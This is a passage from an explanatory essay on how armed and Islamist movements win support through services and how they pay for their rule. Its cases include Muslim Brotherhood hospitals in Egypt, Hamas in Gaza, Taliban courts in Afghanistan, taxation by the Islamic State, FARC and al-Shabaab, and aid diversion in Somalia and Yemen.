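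The average was 0.45 among people who had heard about the ministry and 0.55 among those who had heard about the Brotherhood. The difference is equivalent to one person in eleven moving up a step. A difference this large would occur only about 1% of the time if the description had no effect. Ratings of Brotherhood candidates as honest, capable and approachable also rose, from 0.68 to 0.82 on a similar scale.

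The experiment supports reputation over clientelism as the explanation, because the phone interviewers didn't offer anyone treatment. Brooke also found a clear effect on voting among people who weren't poor, but no reliable effect among the poor, whose votes a party can usually buy more cheaply. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the survey had fewer poor respondents and their view of the candidates also seems to have improved, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

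Brooke also estimated that, among people who already opposed the Brotherhood, about 70% of the effect on voting came from a better opinion of the candidates. That estimate is shaky because the total effect in this small group could have been zero. It also assumes that liking the candidates made people more willing to vote for them, when some may have come to like the candidates because they were already inclined to vote that way.

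The survey took place less than a year after the army overthrew the Brotherhood's president and security forces killed hundreds of his supporters in Cairo. Many people were probably afraid to admit sympathy for the movement, so the low scores are a poor measure of its popularity. The difference between the groups is more informative, since both faced the same government.

The experiment is consistent with Masoud's argument. If a few favourable sentences can win votes, it helps a party to have people in every neighbourhood who will repeat them, and a party with a large religious network can spread such praise more widely than its rivals. The description was also more favourable than the association's accounts, since it mentioned the "poor and destitute" without saying how few of them the hospitals treated.

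The same survey offers little evidence that clinics win votes by making people Islamists. Muslims who heard about the Brotherhood's medical work became slightly more likely to agree that women in their family should wear a full face veil. But they became less likely to want religious authorities to review legislation, a view that an Islamist party would be more likely to need from its voters. Brooke suggests that some may have feared seeming to side with the government's opponents.

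### The elections of 2011 and 2012

On 16 November 2011, twelve days before voting began, the Brotherhood held dozens of marches across Egypt. Brookings' *How Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood is already winning* describes one in Ard al-Liwa, a district of greater Cairo. The march started outside a mosque just after evening prayer, when many members would have been there anyway. Other parties would have struggled to gather a crowd so easily.

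The Brotherhood's Freedom and Justice Party also used medical services in its campaigning. It worked with local branches of other Islamic charities, one of which hosted the party's travelling clinic in the southern city of Aswan in July 2012. Brooke argues, according to Tomerlin's (2021) review of his book, that the Brotherhood gained because it served middle-class people who could change their vote, just as elections in middle-class areas were becoming more competitive.

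The Brotherhood's party and its allies won close to half the seats in parliament. Al-Nour, a party founded months earlier by Salafis, who follow a stricter form of Islam, came second. It had no hospital network to match the Brotherhood's, so its success fits Masoud's explanation better than Brooke's. But Salafi charities also ran clinics, and some al-Nour candidates advertised their links to one of these charities, so voters may have credited the new party with the charity's work.

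In May 2012 the Brotherhood's candidate, Mohammed Morsi, won only about a quarter of the vote in the first round of the presidential election, though he narrowly won the run-off in June. The hospitals had hardly changed since the parliamentary vote, so something else must explain the Brotherhood's much smaller share. Morsi faced different rivals, and voters had watched the Brotherhood in parliament for several months.

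A party can also easily lose its reputation for competence once in office. Scholars in a debate reported by Good Authority made this point about Morsi, whose poor record as president undermined the reputation that had attracted voters. Running a good hospital had also given the Brotherhood no control over the army or the police. Carnegie Endowment (2014) adds that Morsi failed to placate the old state or win over other politicians.

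### How Egypt seized the charities

In September 2013 a Cairo court ruled against the Brotherhood and set up a committee to trace its assets. By the end of December the committee had a list of 1,142 organisations, and newspapers had published a separate list of 87 schools. The government froze their money. The Islamic Medical Association appealed in a front-page advertisement in a state newspaper on behalf of its two million patients, including kidney patients and premature babies.

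The government knew that closing the hospitals could cause unrest, so it kept them open and replaced the people in charge. *The Muslim Brotherhood's social outreach after the Egyptian coup* (Brooke, 2015) reports that the government took over the association and its property, worth about $39 million, in January 2015. The new chairman was Ali Goma'a, a former Grand Mufti who had urged soldiers and police to shoot pro-Morsi protesters. One patient complained that the hospitals were now run by someone dangerous to the people they served.

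Patients depended on the hospitals but didn't need the Brotherhood to own them, because the same doctors could keep working under a new board, at least for a while. The Brotherhood was therefore much easier to remove than the hospitals were. Lebanon's government would find it harder to take hospitals from Hezbollah, whose fighters could resist.

Obeying the law made it easier for the government to dispossess the Brotherhood. The Brotherhood had registered its charities with the social affairs ministry, so the government already had their names and addresses. The ministry could dissolve a charity and then decide whether the charity could challenge the decision in court. Between late February and mid-March 2015, it dissolved 380 of them. An ideologue of the group that killed Sadat had warned decades earlier that registered charities would always have to follow the state's instructions.

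The schools held out longer because many belonged to individual Brotherhood members. Their owners could argue in court that the ruling against the organisation didn't cover private property, and in late 2014 judges sided with the owners of nine schools. Some school boards ignored orders to dissolve. In February 2015 the education minister claimed the schools were "85% under control", and a new anti-terrorism law that month made it easier to seize members' personal property.

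Some of the Brotherhood's reputation outlasted its network. About five years after the ban, the Washington Institute found that 33% of Egyptian Muslims still had at least a somewhat positive view of the movement, almost the same share as in 2015 and 2017. The poll doesn't show whether they were thinking of its clinics, its religion or its treatment by the government.

### Gaza and the vote of 2006

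Hamas also grew out of a charity. In 1973 Ahmed Yassin, a preacher from the Palestinian branch of the Muslim Brotherhood, founded al-Mujamma al-Islami, the Islamic Centre, in Gaza. It ran mosques, clinics and kindergartens under Israeli occupation, with a licence from Israel. Yassin and other Brotherhood members founded Hamas in 1987, at the start of the first Palestinian uprising. Islamic charities and the committees that distributed zakat, the alms Muslims owe the poor, kept operating alongside it, though people disagree about how many Hamas controlled.

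Researchers also disagree about what the charities were for. Matthew Levitt, whose work Brooke discusses, argues that the schools, orphanages and summer camps were part of Hamas's "apparatus of terror" and taught children to want to die as martyrs. Sara Roy, who studied Islamic associations in Gaza, argues that they mostly built up community life and had much less power to radicalise people than critics supposed. Both could be right about different institutions, since a summer camp has more chance to indoctrinate a child than a dental clinic does.

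In January 2006 Hamas won 74 of the 132 seats in the Palestinian parliament, and Fatah, which had run the Palestinian Authority since its creation, won 45. The vote for national party lists was much closer, with 44% for Hamas and 41% for Fatah. Hamas got most of its lead in seats from the local districts, where rival Fatah candidates often split their party's vote.

Hamas must have offered voters more than a way to punish Fatah for corruption. Many observers thought that was what voters were doing, and Hamas encouraged it by running under the name Change and Reform. But voters who only wanted cleaner government had other choices, including the Third Way, a small party led by the reformist former finance minister Salam Fayyad, which won just two seats. Hamas's charities may have made its promise of honesty more believable, as Brooke's account would suggest, but its far larger organisation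 and its record of fighting Israel may also have won votes. We can't separate these effects from the election result alone.

### What happened when Hamas had to govern

Hamas drove Fatah's forces out of Gaza in 2007 and took over the ministries, police and courts. It then had to answer for power cuts and unpaid salaries as well as the state of clinics, and a blockade by Israel and Egypt made all of these problems worse. In a survey that Arab Barometer had almost finished when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, most people in Gaza said they had little or no trust in the Hamas government.

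The war then changed opinion in a way that services can't explain. In December 2023 the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research found that support for Hamas had more than tripled in three months in the West Bank, where Hamas did not govern, but had barely risen in Gaza, where it did.

The plan behind the October 2025 ceasefire barred Hamas from any role in governing Gaza and gave day-to-day control of public services to a committee of Palestinian technocrats. Like Egypt's takeover of the Brotherhood's hospitals, the plan put new managers in charge of services that people still needed. But Hamas still had its guns, and within days of the ceasefire its police were back on the streets in areas that Israeli troops had left.

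## Why did Afghans take disputes to Taliban courts?

A court's ruling on who owns a field lasts only as long as somebody enforces it, and a new authority may decide the case the other way. Rulings are therefore harder to transfer than hospitals like the Muslim Brotherhood's, which Egypt's government could take over and keep running.

The Taliban, an Islamist movement led by clerics, governed Afghanistan from 1996 until the American-led invasion of 2001. They fought the new government for most of the next twenty years and retook power in 2021. *Life under the Taliban shadow government* (Jackson, 2018) found that judges were the first part of their insurgent government to work in practice, appearing around 2006. The study draws on interviews with 162 people, including Taliban members, officials, aid workers and civilians.

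### A land dispute in Paktia

Wali Khan grew up in a refugee camp in Pakistan and moved to Paktia, in eastern Afghanistan, in 2008. He tried to reclaim 70 acres that he believed were his, but the powerful Ahmedzai tribe said the land was theirs. By 2012 both sides had taken up arms. Khan thought the government's courts were corrupt and slow, so he proposed a Taliban court, and the Ahmedzais agreed.

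*The Ruling Class*, by Yousafzai and Moreau, relies mostly on Khan's account for what happened next. He travelled to the mountains near the Pakistani border, expecting a courtroom full of clerks, and found an almost empty mud hut. The judge arrived on a motorbike, questioned Khan in a nearby mosque, took notes and said he would send fighters to summon the ten Ahmedzais who claimed the land.

Ten days later, two judges heard both sides for three hours and rejected some of the Ahmedzais' documents as forgeries. At a second hearing six days after that, Khan produced three witnesses aged between 90 and 95, who said the land belonged to his family. A week later, a little over three weeks after first meeting the judge, Khan received a written, stamped verdict against him.

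Khan complained that the verdict was unclear but respected it because he believed it followed Islamic law. He appealed to a higher Taliban court in a refugee camp in Pakistan, but had to wait for the snow to melt in the mountain passes. Habibullah Haqqani, the judge most likely to hear the appeal, said he had decided 55 appeals in the previous year and overturned ten verdicts.

Haqqani also claimed that 99% of the people who appealed to his court accepted and carried out his decisions. That is weak evidence that they thought the decisions were fair, because anyone who defied a Taliban verdict could expect gunmen to come at night and enforce it on the spot.

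### The same case in a government court

A government court would have charged Khan fees, and he might also have had to pay a bribe. The Ahmedzais, whom he described as "strong, rich, and influential", could probably have paid a larger one. *Courting Civilians During Conflict* (Grasse, Sexton and Wright, 2024) reports that government courts also had a long backlog of property disputes, some dating from the Soviet war of the 1980s. Many villagers found the courts hard to reach and their Western-style procedures unfamiliar.

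A government judge from Ghazni province admitted to Yousafzai and Moreau that corruption was endemic, but he defended the delays. He said his courts needed time to study documents and hear witnesses, while Taliban trials were quick and usually unfair. In Khan's case, the Taliban judges studied documents and heard witnesses too, though the two hearings together took less than a day.

Khan could also have gone to a council of elders, but there were too many to choose from. A UN official said in 2010 that Paktia alone had four types of council for private disputes. The American aid agency, US special forces, the provincial governor and the central government each had its own, so a family that lost at one council could try another.

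In 2020 John Sopko, the American official who oversaw spending on reconstruction, told Congress that he hated the Taliban's "brand of justice" but that the average Afghan found it better than the government's. Three Afghans he worked with had advised their families to use Taliban courts.

### How the Taliban built a court system

The French sociologist Adam Baczko interviewed Taliban judges and people who had used their courts during fieldwork between 2010 and 2016, according to Afghan Eye's *How the Taliban Won?* (2023). In *The Taliban Courts in Afghanistan*, he argues that the Taliban used law as a weapon against far better equipped armies. He summarises his findings in SSRC's *How the Taliban Justice System Contributed to their Victory in Afghanistan*.

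Most of the judges had studied for about ten years at madrasas, or religious schools, of the Deobandi movement, a conservative branch of Sunni Islam, in Afghanistan and Pakistan. They had learned the same body of case law, so judges who had never met would tend to rule alike. The Taliban didn't have to train them from scratch or write a legal code. The schools were also formally independent of the Taliban, so a villager could respect a judge's learning without trusting the movement that had appointed him.

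The Taliban moved judges around the country and monitored their work. A judge from another province was less likely to have a cousin in the case or to owe a favour to a local landowner. According to Jackson, litigants could appeal from a district court to a provincial one, and then to a supreme court in Pakistan. In most places the judges worked without courthouses or robes, which would have helped foreign troops find them, and relied instead on a predictable procedure.

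The rules were supposed to apply to commanders too. Taliban leaders used judges to discipline their own men, and lesser commanders gradually complied. But the judges had no police and needed fighters to enforce their rulings. The most powerful commanders could resist, and the leadership had to bargain with them. A farmer was probably much less likely to succeed with a complaint against one of these men than with one against a neighbour.

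### Why justice is a cheap way to gain authority

Courts cost far less than the housing aid and hospitals Hezbollah pays for. A Taliban judge needed a motorbike, a few books and the support of gunmen the movement already had. Jackson cites an estimate of 500 judges in 2010, or little more than one for each of Afghanistan's 398 districts.

Each case also brought the court some recognition. The Ahmedzais, whatever they thought of the Taliban, treated a Taliban judge as entitled to decide who owned their land when they turned up with their documents. Some people who lost their cases also accepted the court's authority. One man quoted by Grasse and colleagues said he wasn't upset with the judges, because they had followed Islamic law and he could not oppose it.

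People who won a case then had a reason to want the Taliban to stay, which Grasse and colleagues call a vested interest in rebel rule. In Andar, a district of Ghazni, two families disagreed about whether a sale of land in the 1950s had included a vineyard. A Taliban judge ordered them to bring their papers and ruled after two days that the vineyard still belonged to the seller's family. If the government had retaken the district, the other family could have asked government courts to reverse the decision.

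However, a ruling that gives the winner a reason to want the Taliban to stay also gives the loser a reason to want them gone. In a hypothetical dispute over a $10,000 vineyard, suppose the winner has a 95% chance of keeping it while the Taliban stay. If they leave, the case reopens and each family has a 50% chance of getting the vineyard. The Taliban's departure would then cost the winner $4,500 on average, and the loser would gain the same amount.

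The balance changes if reopening the case would cost each family $1,000 in guards and damage. The winner would then lose $5,500 if the Taliban left, while the loser would gain only $3,500. The neighbours, who have no claim to the vineyard, could only lose from a new feud. The argument for dependence therefore relies heavily on people like them, who were never party to the case.

In Ghaziabad district, for example, two families took a dispute over a forest to arbitration, but the loser ignored the result and nobody punished him. Taliban judges then settled the dispute by threatening arson against whichever family broke their ruling. Even villagers with little sympathy for the Taliban approved, because the feud had made the whole village unsafe.

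People who won a case had reason to worry about a change of control. Jackson found that where districts passed back and forth between the government and the Taliban, people often had their cases tried again. When the Taliban captured towns, they also took land deeds, marriage records and prosecutors' files, and they bribed or forced officials to steal others. Judges said they wanted accurate records of ownership and earlier rulings, but holding the deeds would also have made the Taliban harder to replace.

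### Schools and clinics that others paid for

By the late 2010s the courts were part of a "full-fledged parallel political order", according to Jackson and Weigand's *The Taliban's War for Legitimacy in Afghanistan*. Unlike Hezbollah, the Taliban mostly supervised schools and clinics that the government, aid agencies and foreign donors paid for.

Jackson reports that in Taliban areas, monitors visited classrooms and checked attendance registers, and teachers lost pay if they missed more than a day a month. Most people she interviewed thought the schools ran better as a result. Elsewhere teachers often failed to turn up, and one Afghan school in twelve existed only on paper. Pupils in Taliban areas still used state textbooks, but the Taliban commonly removed those on the constitution and Afghan culture, and Jackson couldn't find a single girls' secondary school open in an area of heavy Taliban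 influence.

The Taliban also checked whether clinic staff came to work and whether medicines had expired. In spring 2017 they pressed aid agencies and the government in at least 14 provinces for more staff, equipment and hospitals. Clinics in Uruzgan province closed for three months before the two sides agreed. Taliban fighters needed treatment too, so the campaign was probably partly for their benefit.

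Jackson concludes that the Taliban governed territory before capturing it. A Taliban judge or school monitor could work in a district where the government still held the main town. The schools and clinics gave residents less reason to fear the Taliban's departure than the courts did. If the monitors left, the state and its donors could keep paying the teachers, though fewer teachers might turn up.

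### What the surveys found

Grasse and colleagues used surveys that NATO commissioned every three months between late 2008 and May 2014, and field reports on where Taliban courts were operating. The Taliban did not choose at random where to set up courts, so the researchers compared districts with courts to a weighted mix of districts without them. They chose the weights so that opinion and violence had followed the same path in both groups before the courts arrived.

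After a Taliban court arrived, the share of people who said they would take a dispute to a state court fell by 7 percentage points, from an average of 46%. The share who thought a Taliban return would be good for the country rose by 5 points, from an average of 21%. Violent disputes between civilians also became less common, especially over land. Ordinary crime did not change, which makes it less likely that people had stopped reporting violence.

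Insurgent attacks increased at the same time. The average district with a Taliban court had more than 30 additional close-range attacks a year. People who were willing to use government courts were also more willing to report roadside bombs, so the Taliban may have gained by drawing them away from those courts. An Afghan lawyer told The National, in *Afghans flock to Taliban courts seeking swift justice*, that the Taliban courts helped the group recruit, but Grasse and colleagues found no sign of this.

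These surveys asked people where they would take an imaginary dispute. They didn't ask whether people had used a court or thought its ruling fair, so they don't measure satisfaction. Respondents may also have been afraid to praise the government. Grasse and colleagues doubt that reluctance to answer honestly explains the whole change in opinion, but they found that the Taliban intimidated civilians more after the courts arrived, which would have given people more reason to be careful.

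A military offensive that began at the same time as a court could also have changed opinion. Tests showed few differences between the two groups of districts before the courts arrived, and the results held after allowing for how much control the Taliban already had. The evidence that the courts affected opinion is fairly strong, but the effect was modest, and most people still did not want the Taliban back.

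### Who could refuse?

Khan supported the Taliban's courts, but he told Yousafzai and Moreau that "we don't want to be ruled by" the Taliban. A litigant may go to a Taliban court for a quick ruling and still hope that the government wins the war.

Once a case had begun, the people involved had little control over it. In Helmand, a teenager called Abdul accidentally broke another boy's arm, and the injured boy's parents asked the Taliban to make him pay the medical bills. The judge jailed Abdul. The parents had not wanted this, and they feared that Abdul would die in an air strike and that the two families would become enemies. They begged the judge to release him and paid his fine, which in effect went to them.

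Losers could appeal, but Jackson found that few dared to, and the appeals she heard about usually came from powerful families or businessmen. Haqqani's ten overturned verdicts may therefore be weak evidence of a poor farmer's chances. People accused of spying faced a separate military process and a possible death sentence. In Kunduz the Taliban broadcast confessions from mosques after Friday prayers.

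Some Afghans, particularly in cities, could choose between state courts, Taliban courts and local elders. Elsewhere, people came to have fewer options. *Rebel rule of law*, a study of western and north-western Afghanistan, found that the Taliban used their courts to weaken state courts and replace customary ways of settling disputes. Where this happened, villagers who went to a Taliban judge may have had no alternative.

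The courts were especially harsh towards women. Baczko writes that judges punished women and men who broke gender rules in public, but left the male head of the family to deal with violence inside the home. In some areas the Taliban set a single bride price, often well below what women would have set. Grasse and colleagues found no difference between men and women in how the courts affected support for a Taliban return, but women's views are hard to establish. Jackson found women under Taliban control even harder to interview than Taliban members, and these women made up only a tenth of her interviewees.

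### After the Taliban took the state

Baczko argues that Afghans accepted Taliban courts largely because they compared well with the government's. After the Taliban won in 2021, there was no rival court left to reopen a land case that a Taliban judge had decided, as the winning family had feared and the losing family had hoped. The Taliban also had to pay civil servants and govern cities, whereas for years they had chosen to provide only the few services they could offer cheaply and better than the state.

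Some courts carried on much as before. A documentary filmed in Musa Qala, in Helmand, shows one that was already operating before American troops left. *Swift Justice looks inside a Sharia courtroom* reports that the court appears to have popular support and that people trust the judges' religious authority. Residents also say that American and allied forces killed extraordinary numbers of civilians there, so some of the court's popularity may come from hatred of those forces. The footage may also overstate people's satisfaction, since litigants filmed in a Taliban courtroom have good reason to appear satisfied.

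The Taliban government says it has brought peace, and a widely used count of conflict deaths suggests that Afghanistan has been at peace since 2022. But Durham University's *Taliban claims five years of peace in Afghanistan* (2026) warns that security conditions are hard to verify because the regime tightly controls information. Satisfaction with the courts is probably even harder to check, because anyone who complains about a judge is now criticising the state.

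## How do insurgents pay for their rule, from taxes and from aid?

Taliban courts were cheap to run, but the gunmen who enforced their rulings needed food, weapons and pay. Many armed groups cover these costs by taxing the civilians they rule. Some also take a share of the food and medicine that foreign agencies send to those civilians.

### What a tax does besides raising money

Armed groups often levy taxes that bring in very little. The Taliban charged Afghan households what they thought was a fair price for electricity, which did not necessarily cover the cost of producing it. The Pakistani Taliban made large sums from trade and construction, yet also collected about $2 a month from residents. In *Beyond Greed*, Bandula-Irwin, Gallien and colleagues (2022) reviewed 41 armed groups and argued that the desire for revenue can't fully explain such taxes. They were looking for the range of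 motives, so their review doesn't show how often each one matters.

Armed groups tax people partly to gather information. To tax a shop, a collector has to know where it is, who owns it and roughly what it earns. The group can also use that information to find recruits or identify families who might oppose it. In Myanmar, the village branches of the Karen National Union, a rebel organisation, collect taxes, organise social services and identify recruits.

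Taxes also show who rules. When Somalia's government introduced a 5% sales tax, al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda affiliate fighting to overthrow the government, threatened banks and mobile-money firms that applied the tax, according to Garowe Online's *Al-Shabaab Threatens Financial Institutions Over Somalia's New 5% Sales Tax*. In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers taxed government employees considerably more than other people, which diverted some of the state's payroll to the rebels and penalised people for working for the state.

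People who pay may come to expect something in return, even if it is only a hearing. Poor Afghan farmers pleaded poverty and asked their elders to bargain for them, and the Taliban sometimes demanded less. Bandula-Irwin and colleagues follow the political scientist Mara Revkin in separating taxation from theft. They count a payment as a tax if it follows publicly known rules and the collector justifies it as serving the public, even if people pay it out of fear.

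Payments are better evidence of legitimacy when a group can't easily force people to make them. In southern Thailand, the separatist group BRN collects what it calls voluntary donations in areas where the Thai army is too strong for the group to use force openly. Some donors may fear punishment later, but probably not all do.

### Oil and taxes in the Islamic State

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that ruled large parts of Syria and Iraq in the mid-2010s, sold oil as well as collecting taxes. The US Treasury estimated that it made about $1 billion in 2015, half from each, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Bandula-Irwin and colleagues cite lower estimates for 2014–2017 ($300–400 million from taxes and $150–450 million from oil and gas) and warn that all these figures are rough.

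Rebels with oil may still tax the people they govern, even though selling crude is easier than assessing thousands of shops. *What Explains Taxation by Resource-Rich Rebels?* (Revkin, 2020) compares the 19 Syrian districts that the Islamic State governed and finds that its taxes and similar charges were about as common in districts with oil as in those without. Revkin attributes them to the group's ideology and the cost of its wars.

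The Islamic State had an ideological reason to tax. It claimed to be a caliphate and regarded collecting zakat as one of a Muslim ruler's duties, so stopping because it had enough oil money would have weakened that claim. It also used charges to influence behavior. Men who refused to enlist, for example, had to pay a "tax in lieu of jihad".

Losing oil money made the Islamic State tax more. In *Armed Group Funding and Adaptation*, Fawcett Weiner studied how the group's taxes in Syria changed when oil prices fell between August 2014 and January 2016. Before the fall, taxes were similarly low in areas with and without oil. Afterwards, the group added new taxes in the oil-producing provinces, mainly on property and income. These were expensive to administer but brought in more than taxes at the border.

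The group did not loot more in those provinces, which fits Olson's account of a stationary bandit who expects to stay. But in September 2014 an American-led coalition began bombing the group and oil installations in Syria. The bombing reduced the group's oil income and made the war more expensive around the time oil prices fell, so the fall in price may not have been the only reason for the new taxes.

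Sources disagree about what the Islamic State's taxpayers got in return. Revkin, in *Does the Islamic State Have a "Social Contract"?*, argues that the group made its bargain with civilians mainly through its legal system, and that their cooperation was closely related to how legitimate they found its institutions. The European Institute of Peace describes its rule in north-east Syria as mainly extractive and says it stopped providing local services once the coalition and Kurdish-led forces closed in. Both accounts could be right, because taxes that paid for working courts and clean streets in 2014 might have paid only for the war by 2017.

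### FARC and the people who could pay

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) were Marxist guerrillas who fought the state from 1964 until a peace agreement in 2016. They first banned coca, the raw material of cocaine, as counter-revolutionary. Later they took 10% of coca and poppy yields, and eventually joined the drug trade themselves.

FARC raised much of its coca money through *gramaje*, a tax on the buyers who came to farming areas for coca paste. A few buyers carrying cash along a handful of rivers and roads were easier to tax than thousands of scattered farmers. The farmers probably bore part of the tax anyway, because buyers would try to make up for it by paying them less. In some areas FARC limited this by setting a minimum price for paste, which gave farmers a reason to want the guerrillas around.

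In 2000, FARC also issued "Law 002", which ordered people and companies with more than $1 million in assets to pay a "peace tax". FARC threatened to kidnap anyone who refused and hold them until they paid. Law 002 resembled a tax because it was a published rule with a political justification. But a cattle rancher who paid got little in return except not being kidnapped by FARC, so his payment was extortion. The poor majority owed nothing under the law, and some of them may have thought it fair.

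### Al-Shabaab's tax offices

Al-Shabaab taxes far more kinds of people than FARC did. It has one office for cash and another for payments in kind, such as crops and livestock. Clan elders collect some of the money, and in return al-Shabaab avoids punishing cooperative clans and helps settle their disputes.

Al-Shabaab's intelligence wing, the Amniyat, enforces payment. According to African Arguments' 2026 analysis *What Al-Shabaab Understands About Somali Authority*, the Amniyat keeps a registry of what people own across much of south-central Somalia, including parts of Mogadishu, the capital, that the government claims to control. Al-Shabaab uses the registry to assess zakat, and people who refuse to pay risk execution.

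Al-Shabaab sets zakat at 2.5%, the usual Islamic rate, but applies it to the value of a business before profit, whereas under Islamic law traders owe a share of what they have at the end of the year. A shop worth $40,000 that makes $2,000 in a bad year would owe $1,000, half the owner's profit. The money was originally meant for the poor, and the first head of the zakat office, Sheikh Fuad, gave them everything he collected. Al-Shabaab dismissed him after a year, and the poor have received only a small fraction of the money since.

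Al-Shabaab also has people inside Mogadishu's port and threatens importers until they pay a levy on their cargo. Stallholders in the city's Bakara Market pay the group $50 to $250 a month. These traders live under a different government, so they get little from al-Shabaab beyond safety from its attacks.

Businesses face danger whether or not they pay al-Shabaab. The UN Panel of Experts (2025), which monitors sanctions on al-Shabaab, reports that in February 2025 the government threatened legal action against Mogadishu businesses that paid the group. The government had already ordered businesses to install security cameras to help it track al-Shabaab in the city. In October and November 2024 alone, there were ten attacks on business centres and owners that had complied with the order.

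Estimates of al-Shabaab's total income vary. In 2020, the Hiraal Institute, a Somali research organisation, put it at at least $15 million a month, or $180 million a year, with more than half coming from Mogadishu. The UN Panel of Experts later reported that the group made over $150 million in 2023. The panel gave no new total in 2025 because its finance expert started work only weeks before the deadline, but it concluded that the group still raised more than enough to fund its insurgency.

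In September 2026, allAfrica's *Somalia* reported an estimate by Jethro Norman, a researcher at the Danish Institute for International Studies, that al-Shabaab collects $100–150 million a year in taxes. He put the government's own revenue at slightly more than $250 million. By these estimates, an insurgent group without international recognition collects 40–60% as much as the state. Estimates of al-Shabaab's income count different things and rely on partial information, so the lower recent figures don't show that the group is getting poorer.

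The three groups' systems compare as follows:

| | Islamic State | FARC | Al-Shabaab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it taxed | Trade, property, income and harvests | Coca buyers and the very rich | Lorries, port cargo, farms, livestock and businesses |
| Rate | 2.5% zakat on money, plus other taxes | 10% of coca yields; a sum set by FARC for the rich | 2.5% zakat; fixed charges on lorries |
| Collector | Zakat office and other departments | Local FARC units | Two tax offices, with help from clan elders |
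| Receipt | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Penalty | Fines, confiscation or prison | Kidnapping | Armed attack or execution |

FARC could raise a lot of money from a few payers, so it had less need to register everyone else. Al-Shabaab has no comparable export and needs to know what ordinary people own. Its need for money may be one reason it has built a more extensive administration. Congolese armed groups similarly built tax offices in gold-mining villages, where the gold itself was easy to hide.

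### One lorry on the road from Kismayo

One of the main roads out of Kismayo, a port in southern Somalia, runs to Garissa in Kenya. Soldiers of the national army or the regional government control the way out of the city. Rift Valley Institute's *Navigating Trade Controls* reports that transporters pay at every checkpoint that government-allied forces control. Farther along the road, a lorry driver reaches an al-Shabaab checkpoint. He pays there once and gets a receipt, which gives him free passage at al-Shabaab's later checkpoints on his way to an inland town.

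The receipts can also show what al-Shabaab charges. On one set of journeys, it charged each lorry $300 for transit and $650 for its goods, or $950 in total, according to Garowe Online's *Somalia*. The charge was the same for medium and heavy lorries, so a driver with 10 tonnes would pay $95 a tonne and one with 25 tonnes would pay $38. Al-Shabaab charged less for lorries bound for its heartland.

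A single large charge can be better for trade than several small ones. Suppose 100 lorries a month would use a road if it were free, and every $20 of tolls keeps one away. Someone who controls the whole road earns the most by charging each lorry $1,000, which leaves 50 lorries making the trip and brings in $50,000 a month.

Now suppose that four soldiers each control one checkpoint and keep whatever they take. A soldier who raises his bribe drives some lorries away, but most of the lost income would have gone to the other three, so each ends up charging $400. A lorry now pays $1,600, only 20 make the trip, and the soldiers collect a total of $32,000. The single collector takes $600 less from each driver and earns $18,000 more. This is the same problem as when two rulers tax one valley, and it gets worse with each added checkpoint.

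A research project led by Peer Schouten counted 204 major checkpoints in Somalia between October 2022 and March 2023, according to *Checkpoints and road security*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). A driver who has to pay several bribes of unknown size also has to stop and argue several times, and he can't tell a customer what delivery will cost until he has arrived.

Government soldiers could issue receipts too, but a soldier who pockets his bribes gains nothing by letting a driver through on a colleague's receipt. Al-Shabaab's collectors work for a central finance office, so they can accept each other's receipts at no loss to themselves. The receipts probably also help the office catch dishonest collectors, because it can compare the money they hand in with the receipts they have issued.

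Much of the recent praise for this system comes from one person, the anonymous director of a Mogadishu aid organisation, who told The New Humanitarian in September 2025 that al-Shabaab's rates were fixed and that people could appeal to its courts. African Arguments repeated the account. The Rift Valley Institute's work and Garowe Online's receipts support the claim that al-Shabaab taxes a journey only once. Garowe Online found no sign of a second payment, but unrecorded bribes would not appear on receipts.

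The driver from Kismayo also can't choose between the two systems. Government soldiers don't accept al-Shabaab's receipt, so he has to pay both sides. He may find al-Shabaab more orderly and still wish it would leave the road.

Insurgents can also raise fixed rates without warning. Traders can check a published tariff to see what they owe now, but they have no vote on later increases. In August 2026, new al-Shabaab charges stopped the work of displaced people who transported sand for a living in Baidoa, in south-western Somalia (Osman (2026), in *New tax halts lifeline work for displaced sand transporters in Baidoa*). Al-Shabaab had recently added a levy on scrap metal too.

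### Four ways to profit from aid

An armed group can steal aid, charge the agencies that bring it, decide who gets it, or take credit for it. People often call all of these practices "diversion", although their effects are very different.

Suppose an agency sends 1,000 sacks of flour to a rebel-held town. If gunmen steal 300, the agency can count the missing sacks. If the rebels instead charge $5,000 to let the flour in, every sack arrives, but the agency has less money for the next delivery. If the rebels put 300 of their fighters' relatives on the list of recipients, every sack reaches someone on the list, and an auditor who only counts sacks will find nothing wrong. Or the flour might all go to the right families, who collect it under the rebels' flag and thank the rebels for it.

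Taking credit for services that others help fund can require the least force. In Côte d'Ivoire, rebels captured the north in 2002. From 2003 the government worked with them to keep schools open there, and about 400,000 children continued to receive basic schooling. The government paid for part of this, and its help gave the rebels a reputation for providing education. The Taliban gained in a similar way from schools and clinics that the state and foreign donors funded.

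Al-Shabaab made aid agencies register and pay it fees of up to $10,000, with further charges for some projects, according to *Talking to the Other Side* (2013) by Ashley Jackson and Abdi Aynte. Sanctions prohibit financial dealings with al-Shabaab, so agencies had good reason not to disclose what they paid, and the total is hard to estimate.

The fees also gave al-Shabaab a way to decide which aid organisations could work. In November 2011, during a famine, it banned 16 of them, accusing them of misconduct. Researchers working for the UN's food agency and an American-funded famine monitor later estimated that nearly 260,000 people died in southern and central Somalia between late 2010 and early 2012. Al-Shabaab's restrictions kept food and medical care from people who had few other sources of either, but drought, war, high food prices and a slow international response also contributed to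 the deaths.

Al-Shabaab may have handled the 2017 drought better. African Arguments writes that the group distributed aid paid for by zakat and by businessmen, and that nobody reported starvation deaths in its territory. That is weak evidence that nobody starved, since outsiders could not easily check. In 2025, the UN Panel of Experts found that aid workers still couldn't reach some people in al-Shabaab's strongholds. The panel also noted that the group uses its "purported philanthropy" in propaganda, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much it gives.

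### The Houthis and the food lists

In Yemen, the dispute was largely about who controlled the list of people entitled to food. The Houthis, an armed movement that took the capital, Sanaa, in 2014, govern most of the country's population. At the end of 2018, the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN agency that supplies most of Yemen's food aid, announced that people in Sanaa were not receiving rations meant for them. It had found food on sale in the city's markets and fraud by a local partner connected to the Houthi education ministry, which had helped choose recipients and distribute the food.

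The WFP wanted to register recipients by fingerprint, so that nobody could collect rations under a false name. The Houthis objected that a foreign agency would hold personal data on millions of Yemenis, which they called a threat to national security. They also accused the WFP of sending spoiled food and said it should give people cash instead. In June 2019 the WFP stopped general food aid to 850,000 people in Sanaa, and resumed it two months later after the Houthis agreed to registration.

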